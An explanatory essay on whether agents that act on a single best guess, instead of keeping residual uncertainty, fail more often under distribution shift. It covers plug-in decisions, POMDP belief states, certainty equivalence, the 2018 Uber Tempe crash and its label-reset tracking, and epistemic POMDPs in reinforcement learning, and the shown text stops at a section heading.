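# Are learned agents that discard residual uncertainty brittle under distribution shift?

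## What it means to keep or discard uncertainty

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a driving system, a program that plays video games, a language model that operates software, or a person. Observations rarely show for certain what is going on. A dark shape ahead of a car may be a pedestrian, a shadow or a plastic bag, and the image may fit all three, though not equally well. The agent can act as if the most likely interpretation were true, or it can keep the others and let them affect what it does. The total probability it gives to those other interpretations is its *residual uncertainty*.

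Discarding residual uncertainty saves a great deal of computation and often does no harm in familiar conditions. The hypothesis is that it does harm under *distribution shift*, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it trained on. Such shifts are common. In *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, Paudel (2022) notes that learning methods assume training and test data come from the same distribution, and that robots that perform well in a simulator often do worse in the real world. Experiments are needed to show whether agents that discard residual uncertainty break more easily under such shifts than agents that keep it. The mathematics shows only when the two kinds of agent must behave alike, when they can differ, and how much performance can suffer as a result.

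### Two decision rules

An agent receives an input x, and the world could be in any of several states s. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of x given that state, then rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, p(s | x), which gives the probability the agent should assign to each state after seeing x. A *point estimate* is a single value that stands in for the whole posterior, such as the posterior mean or the most probable state, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. We write ŝ for the agent's point estimate and U(a, s) for how good action a is if the state is s.

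An agent that keeps its uncertainty chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a, s)] = Σ p(s | x) U(a, s), summed over all states s.

An agent that discards it chooses the action a that maximises

U(a, ŝ).

Under the second rule, called a *plug-in decision*, the agent solves the problem as if its best guess were certainly true.

A driving system might assign a probability of 0.2 to the shape ahead being a pedestrian. Braking incurs a loss of 1, from delay and discomfort, and hitting a pedestrian incurs a loss of 100. This example assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that driving on always causes one if the pedestrian is real. There is a 0.8 probability that nobody is there, so the plug-in agent treats the road as empty. Driving on would then incur no loss, so it drives on, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The other agent compares that 20 with the loss of 1 from braking,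 and brakes. Both agents have the same posterior and are right that there is probably nobody on the road, but only the second considers the 0.2 probability of a pedestrian when choosing an action.

For a general probability p, driving on has an expected loss of 100p, so the agent that keeps its uncertainty brakes whenever p is above 0.01. The plug-in agent brakes only when p is above 0.5.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Expected loss from driving on | Loss from braking | Plug-in agent | Agent that keeps uncertainty | Extra loss of plug-in agent |
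|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | drives on | drives on | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 | drives on | brakes | 1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1 | drives on | brakes | 19 |
| 0.45 | 45 | 1 | drives on | brakes | 44 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 1 | brakes | brakes | 0 |

Suppose both systems were trained in clear daylight, where almost every posterior was close to 0 or 1. They took the same actions and earned the same score, so no one could tell them apart from their training records. At night, shapes blur and many more posteriors fall between 0.01 and 0.5, where the two rules lead to different actions. Discarding uncertainty now lowers the plug-in agent's score, though it had no effect in daylight.

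This argument assumes that the daylight training data contained few ambiguous shapes. If there had been many, the plug-in agent would have scored badly and its designers would have noticed. They might then have lowered its braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. That would fix the behaviour completely, but only because the agent would then act on the probability rather than its best guess. A network that learns from reward may also come to brake at ambiguous shapes without computing an explicit probability. Whether an agent keeps uncertainty therefore depends on whether the less likely reading of a shape can change its action.

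### Acting over many steps

Most agents act more than once, and their uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. The standard model of step-by-step decision making is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each move from one state to another, and a reward. The agent in an MDP may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always sees the full current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only observations that depend on the state.

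Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate the difference with a robot that finds its way around an office building. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. No single location summarises that. The robot needs a *belief state*, b, which gives its current probability for every state the world might be in. After it takes action a and receives observation o, it updates the belief by

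b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over the old states s, T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the denominator makes the new beliefs sum to one.

Their smallest example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the opposite way. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal. It should then assign the four squares probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45, so the squares on either side of the goal tie for most probable. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, and the fourth square is the best guess. The agent reaches that guess by carrying all the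 alternatives through both updates. If it had settled on the second square after the first move and set the rest to zero, the discarded possibilities could not have contributed to its next belief under this formula, because each would be multiplied by zero.

An agent can discard uncertainty by storing only its best guess, or by storing the full belief but using only the most likely state to choose actions. Kaelbling and colleagues consider the most probable state as a summary of past experience and judge it "not sufficient in general". *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains*, a 2023 set of MIT lecture slides, describes a rule that solves the fully observable problem and applies the solution to the most likely state, and calls it a "very simple (bad) approximation". The rule's defect is that it chooses the same action whether the agent gives that state a probability of 0.51 or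 0.99.

### When discarding costs nothing

Yet engineers use plug-in rules all the time, and for good reason. Finding the best policy for a POMDP, or even an approximately best one, is PSPACE-hard, as Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-hard problems. Plug-in rules are also optimal for some problems.

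In the simplest case, one action is best under every hypothesis. If the car has to stop for a red light anyway, it does not matter whether the shape behind the light is a pedestrian.

Quadratic costs give a less obvious case. Suppose the agent must choose a number a to match an unknown quantity W, and pays the squared distance between them. Write w for the mean of W. *Certainty equivalence* (2024) gives the short proof, which expands the expected cost into two parts:

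E[(a − W)²] = (a − w)² + E[(w − W)²].

The second part is the variance of W, which the agent's choice does not affect. The best action is therefore the one that would be best if W were certain to equal its mean, whatever the variance. Economists and control engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*, a term Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. It extends to control over time if the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian (bell-shaped). The optimal controller then estimates the state and treats the estimate as exact.

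The result is about the mean and not the most probable value. The two coincide for a Gaussian, and for a lopsided posterior they can lie far apart. Nor does the mean stay safe when costs are not quadratic. If the cost is plain distance, *Certainty equivalence* shows that planning for the mean can cost up to three times the optimum, and gives an example that comes as close to three as one likes. An agent must choose −1 or +1 to match a quantity that is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. The mean is 0, which makes the two choices look equally good. In fact −1 has an expected cost of 1 and +1 a cost of 2.96. (The most probable value would have pointed to the right answer here, so no one point estimate is the safe one.)

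Between these extremes, Bozkurt and colleagues bound the loss from treating an estimate as exact. The bound depends on the expected distance between the estimate and the true state, taken at its worst over all histories, and on how sharply costs and dynamics change with the state. A thermostat that misjudges the temperature by half a degree heats the room only slightly wrongly. In the braking problem, however, the cost of driving on jumps from 0 to 100 between two states that look nearly the same. If those states are one unit apart and the most ambiguous posterior the car meets is 0.2, the one-step bound allows a loss of up to 40 over the optimum, while the actual loss is 19.

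Certainty equivalence also depends on what the agent is uncertain about. In the standard result, the agent is uncertain about the system's state but knows exactly what its own actions do. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, drop the assumption that the agent knows its actions' effects but keep the rest of the problem linear-quadratic. Suppose a policy-maker wants to move an outcome by 1. Setting an instrument to a moves the outcome by aθ, the loss is (1 − aθ)², and θ is known only through a noisy estimate X with standard deviation σ. The plug-in rule treats X as the true θ and sets a = 1/X. A Bayesian with no strong prior opinion sets a = X/(X² + σ²). With σ = 1 and an estimate of 5, the two actions are nearly the same, 0.20 and 0.19. With an estimate of 0.1, they are 10 and about 0.1. If the true effect is 0.5, the plug-in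 action then moves the outcome by 5 instead of 1, for a loss of 16, while doing nothing would give a loss of 1. Small estimates are common enough that the plug-in rule's expected loss is infinite for every nonzero θ, however small the noise. With at least two more targets than instruments, the expected loss becomes finite, though no single bound covers every pattern of noise.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) reports a contrasting result. Its controllers fit a linear model to data, treat the fitted model as the truth, and perform better than earlier methods that explicitly allow for model error. Their shortfall from optimal performance grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The two findings are compatible because squaring makes small errors nearly harmless and large errors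 very harmful, and the trouble in the policy problem comes from estimates whose noise is large relative to the effect. A plug-in rule is a reasonable choice while the model is accurate, but designers can no longer count on that accuracy under distribution shift.

### The value of looking first

So far the agent has had to act on the evidence in hand. Often it could slow down, turn its head or ask. The *value of information* measures how much better an agent could expect to do if it learned something before acting. For a possible observation o it is

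VOI = E( max over a of E[U(a, s) | x, o] ) − max over a of E[U(a, s) | x],

where the outer expectation runs over what the observation might turn out to be. In the braking example, a perfect sensor would let the car brake only for real pedestrians, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Without the sensor the best expected loss is 1. The reading is worth 0.8, and an agent should pay any price below that. Being uncertain costs this agent 0.8. Pretending to be certain costs a further 19.

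The plug-in agent replaces the posterior with its best guess, ŝ, so both terms of the formula equal the utility of the best action given ŝ. Because the agent treats ŝ as certain, no observation can change its belief. It therefore computes a value of zero for every observation and declines any that would reduce its utility at all. Bozkurt and colleagues note, as a limit of their own method, that a certainty-equivalent policy never gives up utility to have the true state revealed, even when that option is available.

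The MIT slides use a textbook puzzle to show how discarding uncertainty can lower returns. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, so an agent that hears a roar on the left should assign a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being there. The plug-in agent treats that position as certain and immediately opens the right-hand door, for an expected return of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Left to choose, it would not have listened even once, because it would already have treated the tiger's position as certain. If an agent instead keeps listening and hears a second roar on the left, the probability rises to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door then has an expected return of about +6.7.

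An agent can also keep its uncertainty for one purpose and discard it for another. The same slides describe a rule called QMDP, which scores each action using the full belief but assumes that the state will become visible on the next step. It brakes for the pedestrian who is there with probability 0.2, but it assigns no value to looking because it assumes it will learn the state anyway. Designers who want a plug-in agent to learn must add exploration separately, as *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* does by having the controller occasionally act at random.

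### Uncertain about what?

The shape on the road makes the agent uncertain about its *present input*. It may also be uncertain about its *learned model*. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that training sets, and many different settings may fit the training data equally well. If one such network gives the shape a probability of 0.001 and an equally credible one gives 0.2, the average is about 0.1, and the car should brake. An agent that runs only the first network drives on. That agent looks as if it respects uncertainty, since it outputs a probability, but it has made a plug-in decision about the model. (Uncertainty of this sort can turn even a fully visible task into a partially observed one, which researchers call an epistemic POMDP.)

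The agent may also be uncertain about the *goal*. Designers specify it through rewards, examples or instructions, which cover the situations they thought of. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes how a designer can misspecify the desired behaviour outside training by never considering what the agent will meet there. If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, the agent has no evidence about which one its designers meant.

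The decision formula is the same in each case, with s replaced by hypotheses about models or goals. The remedies differ, however, since a better camera reduces uncertainty about the current input but doesn't clarify an ambiguous goal.

Uncertainty about the model and the goal is largely *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from limited evidence and more evidence could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance variation that remains however much one learns. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) points out that the source of the evidence also matters. Some uncertainty would vanish for anyone who knew how the data arose, yet no amount of further data from the same source will remove it, while a single sample from elsewhere would. For example, when two goals coincide in training, one episode in which they conflict would separate them, but another million training episodes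 would not.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction as too crude and deriving measures of uncertainty from a particular decision and its losses. The braking example supports the second proposal. A probability of 0.2 is enough to justify braking when the loss from a collision is 100. If the object were a cardboard box and the loss from hitting it were 2, the expected loss from driving on would be 0.4, and both agents would be right to continue. The word "epistemic" is still useful because it identifies the uncertainty that an agent could reduce.

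### When the posterior itself is wrong

All of the above gives the agent a correct posterior, and Kaelbling and colleagues say as much when they assume "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. Distribution shift attacks that assumption, in ways that depend on its kind. Write p for probabilities in training, q for probabilities in use, x for an input and y for its correct label. The definitions in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) are then:

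- **Covariate shift:** q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The inputs change, and the correct answer for each input does not.
- **Prior probability shift**, or label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). The classes become more or less common but look the same as before.
- **Concept shift:** q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). The same inputs now have different correct answers.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard example of covariate shift, a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same, but the model's estimate of p(y | x) was checked only on bright images. On dark images the estimate may be anything, including a 0.001 probability of a pedestrian when a person is in plain view. An agent that keeps this 0.001 as residual uncertainty drives on, just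 as the plug-in agent does.

The damage from label shift is harder to notice. For example, a model might give a faint shape a 0.002 probability of being a pedestrian, which is correct for the roads it trained on. If the car then turns into a street outside a stadium, where the odds of meeting a pedestrian are ten times higher, the correct posterior is close to 0.02, above the braking threshold of 0.01. An agent that keeps its uncertainty still uses 0.002 and does not brake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also counts the arrival of a new class as label shift. That case is worse because a posterior cannot assign any probability to a hypothesis the model does not include.

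Keeping the posterior does not guarantee good performance under shift. It helps if the shift leaves the probabilities roughly right and makes them less extreme, but not if the shift makes them confidently wrong. Averaging over many models can also fail in that case, though it ought to guard against it.

### What a fair test needs

Testing two agents under the same distribution shift would settle the question if they performed similarly in training and differed only in whether they kept residual uncertainty. Matching their training performance rules out the explanation that one was simply better at the task.

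It is hard to ensure that two agents differ only in whether they discard uncertainty. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by D'Amour and colleagues that many models can perform as well as one another on training data and on held-out data of the same kind, while some of them do poorly out of distribution. Two networks may therefore behave differently under shift because training settled on different solutions, whatever their decision rules. This makes a gap between one pair of agents weak evidence about the effect of discarding uncertainty, and a gap that persists over many training runs much better evidence.

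An agent can be cautious without representing uncertainty. A car that brakes at every shape represents none, yet it would beat the plug-in agent at night. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a version of this for policies with more than one target, where the rule with the best worst-case guarantee ignores the data and does nothing. A test that penalizes only rash actions will favor timid agents, so it also has to include situations where holding back leads to worse outcomes.

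The agent's probabilities at the moment of failure also matter. If the system assigned the pedestrian a probability of 0.2 and drove on, it discarded uncertainty that it had. If it assigned her 0.001, the fault lies in the model, because a rule that used the uncertainty and one that discarded it would both have failed. Accidents seldom involve a matched second agent for comparison, so they can usually show at most which of these two cases occurred.

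## The Uber test car that reset its tracking with each new label (Tempe, 2018)

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's logs to reconstruct how the car had labelled Herzberg from moment to moment.

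### From object to predicted path

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system worked. The system detected an object with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and calculated the object's heading and speed. It then labelled the object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted the object's path from the typical goal for that label and the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. For example, it generally gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane.

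When the label changed, however, the system stopped using the tracking history and predicted the path as if the object had just appeared. The system assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

The system generated several possible paths for each object, but based them all on a single label. It could therefore allow for uncertainty about where a vehicle would go, but not about whether the object was a vehicle. Its treatment of objects labeled "other" is especially hard to defend, because it predicted that they would stay put. An unidentified object might do almost anything, so the system should have predicted a wide range of paths.

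### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was driving in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. She was crossing from the left, about 10 feet from the median.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
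| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | can no longer steer around her; withholds braking for one second |
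| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The entries at 4.2 and 3.9 seconds show the effect of the reset. When the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", the system had no history to use, so it predicted that the vehicle would stay still. The label then held for 0.3 seconds, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane. Herzberg had moved less than two feet sideways in that time, too little to outweigh the assumption that vehicles follow lanes. The label soon changed again, and the system discarded even that short history. The same thing happened when it relabelled her a bicycle.

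### What a continuous track would have shown

Herzberg's position and speed did not depend on her label, and the NTSB's measurements allow a rough estimate of both. The road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Subtracting two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a 4-foot bicycle lane leaves about 20 feet between the median and the left through lane. Herzberg was 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, so she had walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.8 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the lane in 2.4 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when she first appears partly inside it in the logs.

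At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet from the point of impact and would reach it in 3.7 seconds if it held its speed. The same extrapolation puts Herzberg about 8 feet into the car's lane by that time. An error of two feet in her first position would change her estimated pace, but the extrapolation would still put her in the lane when the car arrived.

The car also had room to stop without emergency braking, which the system defined as deceleration that exceeded 7 m/s² or increased faster than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, it could have stopped in about 140 feet. Pedestrians often pause at the edge of a lane, so a tracker could not have predicted with certainty that Herzberg would keep walking. But as in the earlier braking example, a modest probability that she would was reason enough to slow down.

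The car needed a belief state that covered the object's label, position and velocity together. A new label should shift probability between the classes and leave most of the information about position and velocity intact. Uber's system discarded its residual uncertainty about the label, and when the label changed, it also discarded measurements that were much more reliable than the label.

Keeping that uncertainty might also have helped the car recognise her. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying animals in video, multiplies each class's probabilities across the frames of a track, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one frame gives vehicle 0.5, pedestrian 0.4 and other 0.1, and the next gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The most likely label changes from "vehicle" to "other", but the products are 0.05, 0.16 and 0.05, so after rescaling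 "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.62. The method assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Successive views of the same unusual shape probably break that assumption, which would make the combined probability overconfident.

Those probabilities are invented, because the NTSB's timeline gives only the labels. "Pedestrian" may have been a close second throughout, or the classifier may have given it almost no probability. If it was given almost none, combining the classifier's outputs would not have identified her as a pedestrian, but a continuous track would still have shown something moving towards the car's lane.

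Other trackers have had a similar weakness. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) notes that some methods match objects from frame to frame only within a class, so a wrong label can easily interrupt the track. Its own method keeps an object's path when the label changes, because it matches objects regardless of class. It still settles on one label for the whole track, the most frequent one.

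### A pedestrian the design left out

Herzberg was walking beside a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the system assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Accounts differ on whether it could have. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's later analysis, it could identify pedestrians there but would not assign them the goal of crossing.

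Uber had not designed the system to handle people crossing away from crosswalks, yet operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained operators for such encounters with motorised dummies. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so either the earlier runs never exposed the weakness or Uber had not corrected it. The distribution shift was between the street and what the designers had planned for. It is not public how often people pushing bicycles appeared in the classifier's training data, so nobody can say how far Herzberg's appearance departed from that data.

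### How much of the crash the reset explains

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a system that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The new system could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that this version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, preventing the crash.

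This result is weak evidence about the effect of the reset itself. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, notes that the new software included other changes. The new software also recognised Herzberg early, so the simulation did not show whether keeping the tracking history would help when an object has the wrong label. Isolating the effect of the reset would have required running the old software with only the reset removed, and Uber reported no such run. The NTSB concluded that some of the changes "could have directly affected the outcome", but did not single out the change to the reset.

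The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. About five months earlier, Uber had begun using one operator per test car instead of two.

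The braking rules also mattered. When the system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to withhold braking for one second in such emergencies, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. Checking again is useful only if the car still has time to act on the result, and this delay used up most of the time left. After that second, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to do so when braking could only make a crash less severe.

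Removing the delay and allowing the car to brake to reduce the severity of the crash would have lowered the impact speed only from the recorded 39 mph to about 35, by a rough calculation from the logged speeds. The reduction is small because the system limited how fast braking could build up. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the same changes would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph.

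Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, after starting to brake only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Even so, if Volvo's braking had been active, it might have prevented her death despite all of the Uber system's tracking mistakes.

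The reset is therefore best understood as one of several faults that together allowed the crash. It is also weak evidence about learned agents in particular, because although the system used machine learning to detect and classify objects and to predict their paths (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*), the reset was part of its engineered design. The crash shows that discarding evidence in this way can be dangerous, but not that training leads agents to do it.

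### Several paths for each road user

Driving systems now commonly predict more than one future for each road user (*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, 2025). In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, trained models on five seconds of each road user's positions, headings and velocities. To evaluate the models, they sampled 64 possible futures and grouped them into 12 representative paths per road user, each with a probability. These models receive the kind of history that Uber's system discarded, provided the tracker that supplies it does not lose the object.

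Uber's system also predicted several paths, so that alone is not enough. The predictions have to include what the road user actually does, and the planner has to take them into account. *CoPlanner* (2025) observes that planning for a single scenario "implicitly commits to one most-likely evolution" of the surroundings. It instead produces a plan that starts the same way for all plausible futures and branches later. *CogDrive* (2025) plans a short emergency path that is safe under every predicted behaviour, and a longer path for when the other road user's intention becomes clear. A car using either method could slow down near a pedestrian who might step out, then decide later whether to stop.

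Developers have added safeguards against mistakes in perception and planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks the path its model proposes. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a system in the company's self-driving trucks for objects that fit no known category. It scores how important it is to avoid each object based on its size, likely material and motion. Near El Paso, it detected a burned-out trailer partly blocking the lane, and the truck drove around it. Both accounts come from the companies and give no failure rates for these safeguards.

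Intermittent tracking remained a problem after Tempe. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) examines a Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The robotaxi lost track of her 2.0 seconds before impact and classified her only intermittently after that. The timeline does not show whether a label change caused the loss.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied policies that learn to drive from data. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read predictions of other vehicles' positions from the policies' internal activity. One policy trained by reinforcement learning covered 99% of the distance to its goals in simulation. Yet in near-collisions, the policies often failed to predict the critical vehicle's movement in time. When the researchers replaced wrong internal predictions with correct ones,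 the plans they decoded from the policies became safer. The policies could use good predictions but often lacked them when needed, and a planner cannot fix that by giving more weight to the predictions it already has.

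## Reinforcement learning agents that repeat a wrong guess

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the total reward it collects in one attempt at a task, or episode, is its *return*. Such agents often do well in the situations they practised and badly in new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) traces part of this weakness to uncertainty that training teaches the agent to ignore. In the paper's first experiment, agents that performed equally well in training then handled their mistakes differently, a comparison the Tempe crash could not provide.

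### One picture, up to twenty guesses

The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a standard collection of clothing images, and guesses which of ten kinds of item it shows. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. Ghosh and colleagues trained their agents on 10,000 pictures and tested them on new ones.

Their main agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action, and took the action with the highest estimate. They gave it a record of every label tried on every training picture, so poor exploration could not explain a failure. On a new picture, the agent either got the label right at once or repeated its wrong first guess until the episode ended. Its only input was the picture, which stays the same after a wrong guess, so the network produced the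 same estimates and the agent chose the same label each time.

Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two variants. One takes the DQN agent's first guess and, if it is wrong, picks labels at random after that. The other ranks the labels with a classifier trained on the same pictures and works down the list, never trying a label twice. All three had the same training performance, but both variants did better on new pictures. The random variant gives the cleaner comparison because it uses the same network as the DQN agent for its first guess, so the gap can only come from what it does after a wrong guess. The other variant uses a separate network, which may have been slightly more or less accurate at classifying clothing.

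An agent's behavior after a wrong first guess matters a lot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent labels 90% of new pictures correctly at the first attempt. If it repeats its mistakes, it misses 20 times on each of the other pictures, for an average of 2 misses per picture. If it guesses at random after a miss, the average falls to about 0.9. If it rules out each label it has tried, it misses at most nine times on any picture, and the average is not far above 0.1 if its second choice is usually right.

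### What each strategy costs

Suppose an agent should give a new picture a probability of 0.8 for "shirt" and 0.2 for "coat". An agent that eliminates options guesses "shirt" first and switches to "coat" if that is wrong. The first guess is wrong with probability 0.2, so the agent makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average.

An agent without memory cannot do this, because it cannot tell its second guess from its first. It can only use the same probabilities at every attempt. If it names the true label with probability q each time, it makes (1 − q)/q wrong guesses on average before it succeeds. Weighting this by the probability p(y) that each label y is the true one gives an expected total of

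Σ p(y) (1 − q(y)) / q(y) = Σ p(y)/q(y) − 1.

The total is smallest when q(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 have a ratio of two to one, so the best memoryless agent guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third. Its expected number of wrong guesses is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

An agent that is 80% sure of "shirt" could say it 80% of the time, a strategy known as probability matching. Every term p(y)/q(y) then equals 1, so the expected number of wrong guesses is the number of labels minus one, however confident the agent is. With two labels that is 1.0, the same as tossing a coin. The agent says the less likely label too rarely, so it needs many guesses to reach that label when it is right.

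| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses at 0.8 and 0.2 | Expected wrong guesses at 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate labels, likeliest first | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Likeliest label first, then a coin toss at each attempt | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Best memoryless policy | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Probability matching | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always the likeliest label | unbounded | unbounded |

The last row is unbounded because the agent never finishes if "coat" is right. With the experiment's limit of 20 guesses, that row becomes 4 in the first column and 0.2 in the second. Discarding a small residual probability therefore does fairly little harm if something outside the agent limits how long it can repeat a mistake.

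If the agent had only one guess, "shirt" would be its best answer. An ordinary image classifier gets only one guess, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that always choosing the most likely label is the right way for it to generalise. The 0.2 becomes useful only because the agent can guess again and knows that its first guess was wrong.

Training does not teach the agent to use that second try. Once the agent knows the label of every training picture, its best policy on those pictures is to give the label immediately, so nothing rewards a sensible second guess. Memory alone would not solve this, because a network that remembered its earlier guesses would still get the training pictures right at the first attempt, and training would do little to teach it what to do after a miss.

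### How a visible task comes to have a hidden part

A picture in this task fully determines its label, so the task is an ordinary MDP with nothing hidden. But an agent that has seen 10,000 pictures still does not know exactly how pictures map to labels, because many mappings fit everything it has seen but give different labels to the next picture. For the agent, it is as if someone had secretly chosen one of those mappings to grade its guesses.

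Ghosh and colleagues turn this observation into a formal model, the *epistemic POMDP*. Let D stand for everything the agent experienced in training and P(M | D) for the posterior over the MDPs that could have produced it. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. Nature draws one MDP, M, from P(M | D) and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.
2. The agent sees the current state s of that MDP, but never learns which MDP it is in.
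3. Rewards and transitions follow M.

The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. Writing J_M(π) for the return of policy π in the MDP M, the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP is

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], averaged over M drawn from P(M | D).

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time, provided that the true MDP is drawn from the prior used to compute the posterior. The formula is the same expected-utility rule as in the braking example, with policies in place of single actions and possible worlds in place of possible road users. Standard training makes a plug-in decision about the model, because it maximises J_M for a single M, the world as it appears in the training data.

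Researchers had long used this construction, called *Bayes-adaptive* reinforcement learning, to decide how an agent should explore while it is still learning. Ghosh and colleagues apply it to an agent that has finished training and gets one episode in a new situation. They conclude from the theory of POMDPs that the best policy usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode carry information about which world the agent is in. The theory also implies that if the agent has no memory, its best policy may have to be random. They suggest that this helps explain why memory and added noise had improved generalisation in earlier experiments.

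### Policies that are right in almost every world

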